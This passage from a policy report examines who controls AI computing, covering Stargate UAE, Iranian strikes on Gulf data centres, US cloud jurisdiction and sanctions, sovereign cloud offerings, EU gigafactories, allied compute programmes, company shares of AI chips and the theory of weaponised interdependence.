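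Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's leading AI company, in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. No Gulf fund is known to have as clear a say in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even non-voting shares can give investors some influence if the company expects to need more money. In a 2025 memo to staff, published by WIRED, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would accept purely financial investments from the Gulf but recognised that the hope of future funding could give the investors soft power. OpenAI's need for capital creates a similar risk. Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join its planned $20 billion to $30 billion funding round as it signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

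### Who controls a Gulf data centre

No single party at Stargate UAE has all three powers to deny, direct and own:

| Party | Deny | Direct | Own |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Can cut off power or withdraw permits | Can order services as a customer and influence G42 | Linked to the site through G42 |
| US government | Can refuse new chips | Can restrict some users, but not choose ordinary workloads | No known stake |
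| OpenAI and Oracle, as operators | Can stop running the cluster | Can schedule work within their contracts | Do not own the buildings |
| OpenAI, as developer | Can withdraw its models | Can set their behaviour and terms of use | Owns the models |

The UAE could stop the site fastest, by cutting off its power or cooling. In response, Washington could end the UAE's chip exemption, and other companies would hesitate to build there. If the UAE seized the buildings instead, it might obtain the chips and any model weights stored on them. American officials could withhold spare parts and new chips, but this would not immediately stop the installed machines.

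If Washington withdrew its approval, existing chips would keep working for years, though the site would gradually fall behind. Access to models could end much sooner. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic cut foreigners off from two models within hours, although its legal basis was uncertain.

OpenAI and Oracle would be easier to replace as operators than as American companies approved to receive chips. Until April 2027, they could transfer the chips to G42 without a licence. After that, G42 would need renewed approval or a licence. If OpenAI withdrew only its models, the site could run other models, including the UAE's own Jais and K2 Think, but these might be less capable.

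### Iranian strikes on data centres

Iran attacked commercial data centres during the war that began in February 2026. In March it damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Khaleej Times reports that AWS said drones had directly struck both UAE sites, damaging the structures and disrupting their power supply. According to Reuters, AWS cloud services in the region were still disrupted on 11 September. Customers could move some of their work elsewhere, so not every service was necessarily unavailable for those six months.

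Cloud companies normally spread a region's computing over several sites so that a fire or power cut at one does not stop everything. Attacks on several sites at once can defeat that protection. Khazna told Khaleej Times that all its own UAE data centres kept running, but it had a commercial interest in reassuring customers.

In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened the region's AI facilities again in October.

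The UAE has begun to redesign the campus. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. The plans also include interceptors for drones and missiles, equipment to jam their signals, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. The first phase is due to stay where it is, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

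Spreading the computing across several sites makes one strike less damaging, but each site needs its own grid connection, back-up power and cooling. The distance between sites also makes the campus less useful for training large models, which works best when the chips are close together. Smaller sites would suit inference better.

The attacks probably also made data centres more expensive to insure. Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners need separate cover or have to bear the loss. State-backed companies can absorb these losses more easily than private ones, so governments may play a larger role in financing Gulf data centres.

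### Speed and alliances

Stargate UAE has not yet proved supporters' claim that the Gulf can build data centres faster than the United States can. The partners announced the project in May 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due about 19 months later. In Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024, and the first two buildings were running by September 2025, about 15 months later. The Gulf's advantage may be greater for later phases, when a lack of grid capacity would delay an American site, but the UAE now has to defend those phases and spread them out.

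The diplomatic argument has better evidence. The UAE agreed to reduce its AI ties with China, and later carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that this showed the UAE was a reliable ally. The Commerce Department also cited the UAE's support in the war when it eased the chip controls. But the US and the UAE agreed on their AI partnership in May 2025, nine months before the war, so Emirati military support cannot explain the original decision to share chips.

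Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, replied that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data centre secure. Critics also worry that Chinese companies could obtain the chips or use them remotely. American officials respond that the UAE has committed to preventing diversion, and BIS has an export control officer there. The rules on end users and remote access strengthen that case, but they depend on data-centre companies to report their customers accurately.

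### Money for the Trump family

The most serious conflict of interest involves Tahnoon, who controls G42 and chairs MGX. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a House hearing that the arrangement could be an "illegal pay-to-play scheme", according to Hindustan Times.

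MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin company can earn interest on the money that backs its tokens. At 4%, $2 billion in reserves would earn $80 million a year while the tokens remained in use. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify after BIS promised MGX favourable treatment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

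The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty executives. When regulators approved a World Liberty bank, they made Tahnoon's company agree not to interfere in its management, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Minval Politika's *Шейх из Абу-Даби вложился в криптобанк семьи Трампа*. That agreement limits Tahnoon's influence over the bank but leaves the president with a financial interest in good relations with him.

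No public evidence proves that the investment bought access to chips, and the administration had commercial and military reasons to favour the UAE. But it did so in a way that gives officials unusual discretion. The commerce secretary decides which further companies join the approved list, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, and BIS can extend G42's approval beyond April. Without a published test for becoming a US company, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether G42 met a security requirement or received a favour.

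## Cloud jurisdiction and public computing among US allies

Unlike the UAE, most European governments can buy chips without American approval, but much of their computing runs in data centres that American companies operate. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies held about 15%. A US court may be able to order an American cloud company to hand over a German ministry's files even if they are stored in Frankfurt on machines that only German technicians handle. US sanctions can also force the company to stop serving a customer.

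### American orders for data stored abroad

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails stored in Dublin. The Act settled the matter in the investigators' favour by requiring providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whichever country the servers are in.

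To read someone's emails, US investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. They serve the warrant on the provider, which a court can forbid to tell the customer. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific right to challenge orders that conflict with foreign law, but only the law of countries that have an agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia had agreements in force by 2024, while the EU was still negotiating. EU data protection law does not treat a foreign court order as enough on its own to justify sending personal data abroad, so a company can face contradictory duties.

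In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal affairs director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. Amazon says that since 2020 it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. US authorities can legally demand such data, but there is little public evidence that investigators have used this power against European governments.

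Using a European provider would not remove the problem entirely. In September 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to hand over data stored in France, Britain and Australia to Canadian police. Any country where a cloud company does business can try to make it hand over data stored abroad.

### When customers lost service

Sanctions, by contrast, can stop a service altogether. Under a 1977 emergency powers law, the US president can forbid Americans to supply money, goods or services to a named person or organisation. In February 2025 Trump used it against Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

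Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court. Microsoft also acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account while his colleagues kept theirs. Microsoft has not made clear who disconnected him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

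EU sanctions have had this effect too. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services within days, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. Microsoft said it was talking with the EU about continuing to serve Nayara.

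A provider can also enforce its own terms of use. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after finding evidence that supported press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Some of the data had been stored in the Netherlands. When the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, customers everywhere, including those in allied countries, lost access to two models.

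### What a sovereign cloud can guarantee

Cloud companies have responded with "sovereign cloud" services, which promise customers more local control. These services differ widely, and each safeguard they offer covers a different risk.

Keeping data in the country makes local law apply and local inspection possible, but an American company must still obey US law. Local staff can refuse an instruction from headquarters that breaks local law, but the refusal is effective only if headquarters cannot access the system without them. Encryption helps most with stored data, because the provider can hand over only encrypted files if the customer alone holds the key. But a model has to process readable data. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory until the processor uses it, which protects it from the provider's staff, though the customer then has to trust the chip's designer.

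Local ownership gives the strongest protection against foreign orders, but it does not guarantee software updates, and a cloud without updates becomes less secure within months. Chip supply is the hardest to guarantee, because even a wholly European cloud company buys its AI chips from American designers.

Amazon opened its AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It provides some of these safeguards:

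| Safeguard | What Amazon offers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Data and account records stay in the EU | US courts may still claim authority over the parent company |
| Staff | EU residents run the service | They work for an Amazon subsidiary |
| Encryption keys | Customers can hold their own | Some processing needs readable data |
| Ownership | German companies run it, with EU citizens as managers | Amazon owns them |
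| Software updates | Staff in Europe have a copy of the source code | Amazon develops most new versions elsewhere |
| Chips | Installed chips would keep working if the US link failed | Replacements depend on American designers |

Amazon says the service could keep running indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. That would protect customers from a cut cable or a sudden order to the American parent company. It also helps that most US sanctions programmes do not treat a separately incorporated German subsidiary as a US person. But Amazon's American staff could not help the subsidiary serve a sanctioned customer, and nobody has tested how long it could operate on its own.

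The European Commission published its own criteria in October 2025 for a cloud tender worth up to €180 million. They cover eight areas, including ownership, legal exposure, operations, technology and supply chain. A service receives a level from 0 to 4 in each area. At level 2, EU law is enforceable but important foreign dependencies remain, and at level 4 the EU has complete control. The Commission rejects any bid that falls below the minimum in any area and compares the rest by a weighted score. Supply chain counts for 20% of that score and legal exposure for 10%.

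Amazon's service would probably score well on operations and data but reach only about level 2 on ownership and legal exposure. No cloud that runs on Nvidia chips could reach level 4 for its supply chain. The minimum levels matter more than the total, because without them a provider could offset foreign ownership with good security and low energy use.

### The EU's gigafactories

The EU already has publicly owned computers, which it buys with member states through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second system of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Alice Recoque will use AMD chips.

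Private consortia, by contrast, will build and operate the planned AI gigafactories, and EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy computing time on them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The tender, which opened on 30 July 2026, covers up to four medium-sized sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. A medium-sized site can start with the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100s and expand later. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the hardware.

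Only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion investment is firm EU money, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Under the terms of the tender, the EU will pay up to €100 million for each medium-sized site and €200 million for each large one in the first phase, or €1 billion for all seven. The second phase would add €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed on. If member states match the firm €1 billion, firm public funding would total about €2 billion, or 7% of the advertised total.

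The EU had not chosen any sites by early December. EuroHPC JU (2026) moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 to let governments finish their budget procedures. Bids for large sites were due on 3 December, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports a further extension to the 30th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay "very regrettable" but hoped projects could begin within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Winners will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so the first phase under a contract signed in June 2027 could open as late as December 2028.

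Interest in building AI gigafactories is high, at least on paper. The Commission expected four or five proposals and received 77. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes bids from Telefónica with the Spanish government, from Orange and Iliad, and from a Nordic and Baltic group that would spread its chips over four countries. Deutsche Telekom was still wary of the economics.

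Some participants doubt that enough European companies want to train models. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet, reports that the tender requires an equal split between training and inference, while experts put current demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. The public money covers only the chips, not buildings, power or staff. These complaints come partly from bidders who would benefit from better terms, but the unfunded second phase is still a risk.

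European companies also disagree about who should qualify. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia in which non-European cloud companies have a dominant or controlling position. This would reduce exposure to foreign orders and protect the association's members from their largest competitors.

A separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to speed up private construction and set rules for cloud services in the most sensitive public uses. The Commission aims to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The European Parliament and the member states must both approve the Act, which was not yet law in early December 2026.

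### Britain's fund and growth zones

The British government launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a British AI company in return for shares. By July it had backed four companies, including Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design medicines, and Ineffable Intelligence, which is developing systems that learn from their own experience. The chancellor, John Healey, has since added £140 million, mainly for government purchases from British AI companies and investment in robotics.

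A company can also receive up to 1 million processor-hours on public supercomputers, equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year. Meta reported using about 31 million processor-hours for the largest model it released in 2024, so the allowance suits specialised models and experiments better than a frontier model. The main public machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The state gets a small share in some developers through the fund and controls the supercomputers' computing power, but it cannot replace that power without foreign suppliers.

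In the AI growth zones, private companies own the data centres. The government offers them faster planning decisions, cheaper electricity and grid connections that it hopes will arrive up to five years sooner. It has named zones in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Wales and Scotland. The data centres' tenants can be American, and zone status gives the government no automatic right to use the computers.

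### Japan, South Korea, India and Canada

All four countries combine public and private machines and rely heavily on Nvidia. American cloud companies also operate there. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as providers in both South Korea and India. It also lists the Korean companies KT and NHN in South Korea, and Oracle in India.

Japan's public ABCI system has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. The economy ministry also subsidizes private AI computing. In April 2024 it promised up to ¥72.5 billion (about $470 million) to five companies, most of it to the cloud company Sakura Internet, which buys Nvidia chips. The next national supercomputer, due around 2030, will combine Fujitsu's processors with Nvidia's. Japan comes closer than most allies to having its own hardware and is also funding the chipmaker Rapidus.

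South Korea wanted public bodies to own 51% of its National AI Computing Center, but nobody bid in either of two tenders on those terms in 2025. After the government reduced the public share to below 30%, a group led by Samsung SDS, with Naver, Kakao and KT, made a bid. The centre is to have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. Nvidia separately agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 for government-led projects and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The government is also supporting Korean designers of inference chips.

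India's programme of discounted access to private machines has grown to 34,381 processors at 14 cloud providers, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026). Most are made by Nvidia, and the government pays up to 40% of the user's bill. India is also giving a tax holiday of about 20 years to foreign data-centre operators that serve customers abroad, which brings in investment but does not reserve any computing for Indians.

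Canada set aside C$2 billion in 2024, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers and C$700 million to encourage private data centres. It promised C$240 million of this to Cohere, a Canadian frontier developer, to buy computing at a new data centre in Ontario. CoreWeave runs the site with Nvidia chips and, as an American company, is subject to US orders even though the data centre is in Canada.

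### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI began offering governments a programme called OpenAI for Countries. The company helps them arrange a local data centre, adapts ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and may help set up a start-up fund. In return, partner countries invest in OpenAI's American Stargate project. OpenAI said it would coordinate the deals with the US government, and federal agencies can help finance similar exports.

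OpenAI and the software company SAP announced the German version, for public employees, in September 2025. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is to run it in Germany with 4,000 AI chips. The service uses Microsoft's cloud software, OpenAI's model and AI chips from abroad. Germany gains a local operator that answers to German courts, but the three foreign suppliers could still withhold updates or replacements.

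A government that counts a partner's announcement as national capacity can also lose that capacity without any foreign order, if the partner changes its plans. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale, and said it might use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at first. It paused the project in April 2026 because of energy costs and regulation.

### Where AI computing is and who runs it

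Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities separate three questions: which country the computing is in, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supply the chips. They recorded what nine cloud companies, with about 70% of the world market, offered in each location. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, and only 24 countries had chips suitable for training AI models.

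The method relies on public information, so others can repeat it. But it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with 500 processors counts the same as one with 50,000. It also leaves out public supercomputers, smaller cloud companies and clusters that developers build for themselves.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses estimates of computing performance instead. It puts about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in the United States in 2025, 14% in China and less than 5% in the EU. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, several times as much as all the data centres in the EU.

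Ownership increases American influence further. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Investment is only a rough guide to computing power, and some announced projects may never open. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of world cloud computing exports.

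### Building alone, specialising or pooling

If a country builds its own AI computing cluster, foreign courts and cloud companies cannot easily reach it. The country still has to import the chips, and even the EU struggles to build at scale. Stargate's Abilene site was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips in December 2025, each much faster than an H100. A large EU gigafactory would not have that many chips until after its second phase, several years later. Building at home can also increase carbon emissions. Syed and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would cause 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year on India's grid, but only 412 tonnes in Sweden.

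Specialising means controlling something that the United States also needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea has advanced memory. But ASML depends on American components, which is one reason Washington could press the Dutch to restrict sales to China. Most countries have no equivalent of ASML. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that they focus on making rules and back them with a small amount of pooled computing, arguing that a foreign supplier can ignore the rules in a crisis if the country has no alternative. This costs much less than competing with American companies, but it is unclear how much computing would be enough to make a supplier comply.

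Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour a loose coalition of democracies, led by the United States, that would divide construction according to which members have electricity, land and capital. Members would approve each other's investments faster, agree common rules and perhaps get better access to chips. The paper relies partly on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over 12 years. It includes construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue, and discounts future cash flows at about 6% a year.

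The main finding is that speed matters more than subsidies. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion value, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Most of the cost of delay comes from discounting, since $10 billion received a year late is worth about $9.43 billion today. The paper estimates that a project takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. It acknowledges that much of the data is private and that its revenue forecasts are uncertain.

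The model is good evidence for faster grid connections. It is weaker evidence on whether allies should rely on a coalition, because it measures a company's profit, not a government's control. The paper acknowledges that a Microsoft data centre abroad remains largely foreign-operated. It argues that the host can still tax it, inspect it and require local partners. The host does have those powers, but they would not have kept Khan's email account open. The paper calls worries about American reliability understandable, and answers that US technology is indispensable. Allies' need for that technology gives them a reason to cooperate with Washington, but it also leaves them exposed to Washington's decisions.

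Europeans could pool computing without the United States, and the gigafactories are an attempt to do so. Pooling has caused delays because 18 governments have to find money on the same timetable.

For most allies, a modest public reserve of computing power combined with a speciality is more realistic than independence. If a foreign provider cut off a health service, a supercomputer like JUPITER could run a model whose weights were already public, such as one from the French developer Mistral. This would require neither new chips nor the best available model. The government would have to prepare by copying the software and data, training staff and agreeing which researchers would give up their time on the machine.

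## Who can deny, direct or own AI systems

A European government can keep a public model running on its own supercomputer if an American cloud company cuts it off. It cannot make that company train a new model or share its profits. Other governments have similarly uneven powers over the six parts of the AI supply in this table:

| | Who can deny | Who can direct | Who owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Washington, by export licence; Beijing, at its border; Nvidia and TSMC, by not selling | Nvidia, by choosing among permitted customers | Mostly private shareholders; the US holds a tenth of Intel, and Chinese state funds hold part of SMIC |
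| Electricity | US states and utilities; state planners in China and the UAE | Grid operators; the US energy secretary in an emergency (disputed) | Mostly private companies in the US; the state in China and the UAE |
| Capital | Lenders and investors | The companies that spend it; the US president, for Japan's and South Korea's pledges | Shareholders and bondholders, including Gulf state funds |
| Cloud | The cloud company; the host country; Washington, by sanctions (disputed) | The cloud company, within its contracts | Mostly American shareholders |
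| Models | The developer; China's internet regulator; the US Commerce Department (disputed) | The developer, through training and terms of use | The developer's shareholders |
| Military use | The developer, by withholding new versions; the Pentagon, by excluding a supplier | The Pentagon, within contract limits (disputed) | The developer owns the model; the military holds copies |

The US energy secretary can order power plants to run in an emergency, but how far this authority reaches is disputed, and a federal appeals court has described it as a last resort. It is also unclear who decides which data centres lose power first in a shortage. Federal regulators rejected a plan from the grid operator PJM because it intruded on state authority, while Texas settled the question for its own grid by law.

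American sanctions bind American cloud companies, but they may not bind a German subsidiary that has its own managers and a copy of the software. No court has ruled on such an arrangement.

The Commerce Department's power over AI models depends on whether giving someone abroad access to a model counts as an export. The department withdrew its order against Anthropic before a judge could decide that question. It may keep this power in practice even if it would lose in court, because few companies will risk criminal penalties to challenge it.

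Two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic for insisting on limits on military use. The military can also use a model through another company's software, in which case the developer knows even less about how officers use it. *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026), an investment commentary, cites a Pentagon official's figure that US forces used one such system, Palantir's Maven, for strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

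### Which companies own the computing

Five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives figures for Google and for all Chinese companies combined at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's estimates for the other four American companies. The figures are in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

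| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| All Chinese companies | About 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 5 million | 24% |

Google's figures imply a world total of about 20 million, which is the basis for the other American companies' shares. "Everyone else" includes SpaceX, smaller cloud companies, governments and universities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems built since 2019, found that companies' share of total performance grew rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell.

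Epoch converts chips into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation chip is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

Working out who bought the chips is harder because Nvidia does not publish a full list of customers, though it reports that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's data-centre revenue among customers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it attributes about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. It assigns all chips designed by Google and Amazon to those companies, and all of Huawei's chips to China.

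Epoch AI then repeats the calculation with many plausible values and reports the middle result with a 90% range. For Google's own chips, the middle result is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Figures also differ slightly between Epoch's publications. It puts the five companies' combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, but its newsletter put the share at about two-thirds.

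The estimates count chips when the seller records the revenue, which can be months before the chips are running in a data centre. They leave out chips smuggled into China and the processors that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Peak speed is also a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the capacity to run AI agents with ordinary 8-bit computing power, which grew only 2.6 times. A company with many recent chips therefore probably has more useful capacity than its share suggests.

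The figures are also nearly a year old. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that about 60 large sites had the equivalent of 12 million H100s in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the figure for the end of 2025. The comparison is loose because some of those sites were still under construction, but any company's share could have moved by several percentage points since the end of 2025.

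### Owners, users and countries

The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier AI division 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 615,000. Together they used about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world's total. Much of the rest runs software for other cloud customers or selects the advertisements and posts that people see on Google and Meta.

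OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity. Anthropic gets much of it from Google, which develops the competing Gemini models. Google has good commercial reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer, but in a shortage it could decide how much capacity to keep for itself. The US government could influence that choice only with an unusual order, such as a priority rating under the Defense Production Act.

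A company's share indicates who makes such choices, while a country's share indicates which state can control the machines through its police, courts and electricity grid. If Microsoft installs 100,000 chips in Sweden, they count towards both Microsoft's share and Sweden's, so adding the two shares would count them twice.

The difference between who owns AI computing and where it is located matters most for China. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs and production records, estimates that about 10% of the computing added since 2022 is located in China. The two datasets use different methods, so the gap between these figures does not measure foreign ownership of computing in China. Neither dataset includes the capacity that ByteDance and others rent in Malaysia. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures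 for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public.

### Turning a hub into a weapon

American law applies to most of the companies in the ownership table and to the designers of most of their chips. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government can use such a position against other countries, a practice they call weaponised interdependence. Large networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. Banks in most countries, for example, arrange international payments through the messaging system SWIFT. A government with authority over a hub can hurt countries that don't deal with it directly.

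A government can exploit its control over a network's hub in two ways. Under the "panopticon effect", it uses the hub to learn what everyone else is doing. Under the "chokepoint effect", it cuts an opponent off from the network. Both require a network with a real hub, legal authority over that hub, and domestic institutions that let officials use that authority.

Farrell and Newman tested the theory on two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could collect information and exclude a country, as long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could collect information from companies such as Google, but the United States had no domestic institutions that let it demand that another country be excluded.

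The theory challenges Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's older view that interdependence mostly makes countries vulnerable to one another. They expected several hubs to develop and the imbalances between countries to shrink. China's restrictions on rare earths give their view some support, because they helped Beijing win a concession on chips.

AI chips meet all three conditions for a chokepoint. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are hubs in the supply chain. American law applies directly to Nvidia and reaches TSMC because it uses American tools, though restricting ASML's machines has also needed Dutch cooperation. The Commerce Department has run an export licensing system for decades.

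The panopticon effect is much weaker for chips than for the internet. US officials cannot automatically see where a chip is or who is using it, so they rely on paperwork, inspections and tips. The 2026 reporting rules and the proposed location checks are attempts to get this information.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as an "actor" using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. By that definition, companies can do it as well as states. During a shortage, Nvidia could favour some customers over others, and a cloud company could favour other customers over a developer that competes with it.

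### When restrictions create a competitor

A country that fears losing its supply of foreign chips has to decide how much to spend on a replacement. Suppose a year without them would cost it $10 billion. If it sees a 5% chance of a cut-off in any year, the expected loss is $500 million, and a domestic substitute is worth up to that much extra a year. If a first cut-off raises the perceived chance to 30%, that figure rises to $3 billion. Restrictions can therefore lead a country to fund a competitor that would have made no commercial sense before.

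In 2025, after tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's sales, chips designed by Huawei became the largest source of AI computing power in China, according to Epoch AI. Beijing's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips also contributed. Epoch AI's ranking uses advertised speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform.

Huawei's gains have not made up for the lost imports. The Chinese share of world AI computing fell and was smaller than the share of each of the four largest American owners. Chinese companies have an even stronger reason to replace ASML's machines and imported high-bandwidth memory, but both are harder to copy and neither has an equal Chinese substitute yet. The controls have changed China's chip suppliers faster than its manufacturing abilities.

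Other countries have responded differently. The EU's planned gigafactories will still run on American-designed chips, because European governments consider a complete cut-off unlikely and have no comparable supplier of their own. The UAE reduced its ties with China to get more American chips. Restricting chip exports is most likely to create a competitor when the target country expects further restrictions, can afford years of losses and already has engineers close to a working substitute. Frequent policy changes may be especially damaging to Washington, because they make Nvidia look unreliable even in months when it is allowed to sell.

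The largest shift away from Nvidia's chips so far is by American companies, mostly for commercial reasons. Google's own chips provide more than three-quarters of its AI computing. Joseph Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the five largest cloud operators increased their spending on property and equipment by 87% in a year, to $181.5 billion in the June quarter. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar spent, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Some of the fall may reflect higher spending on buildings or memory. Nvidia loses bargaining power when Google designs its own chips, but the US government loses very little, because Google is also American and its chips depend on the same controlled technology.

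### What governments need from companies

In Farrell and Newman's account, the company at the hub mostly does what its government requires. In a competing account, companies have the stronger position. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that officials depend on private investment for jobs and growth, so they tend to favour business even when nobody lobbies them. A government can forbid Nvidia to sell a chip, but it ordinarily cannot make Microsoft build a data centre. Governments also need these companies' engineers, chips and models for their own AI projects.

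Brian Chen, in *The Big AI State*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes the Trump administration's policy as "derisking", meaning that the public takes on part of an investor's risk. Governments usually do this to attract investment that would not otherwise happen, such as in clean energy. AI already had plenty of private money. Chen argues that easier permits, federal land, loans and tax relief instead make investors' returns more certain, while the public gets no share of them.

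One of Chen's examples is the exemption of computer equipment from tariffs, worth an estimated $19 billion in 2025. That is more than twice what the government put into Intel, for which it did receive shares. Like other such estimates, this one may be too high, because companies might have bought less equipment if they had had to pay the tariff. Chen wants the government to use the same powers to benefit workers and local communities, rather than withdraw.

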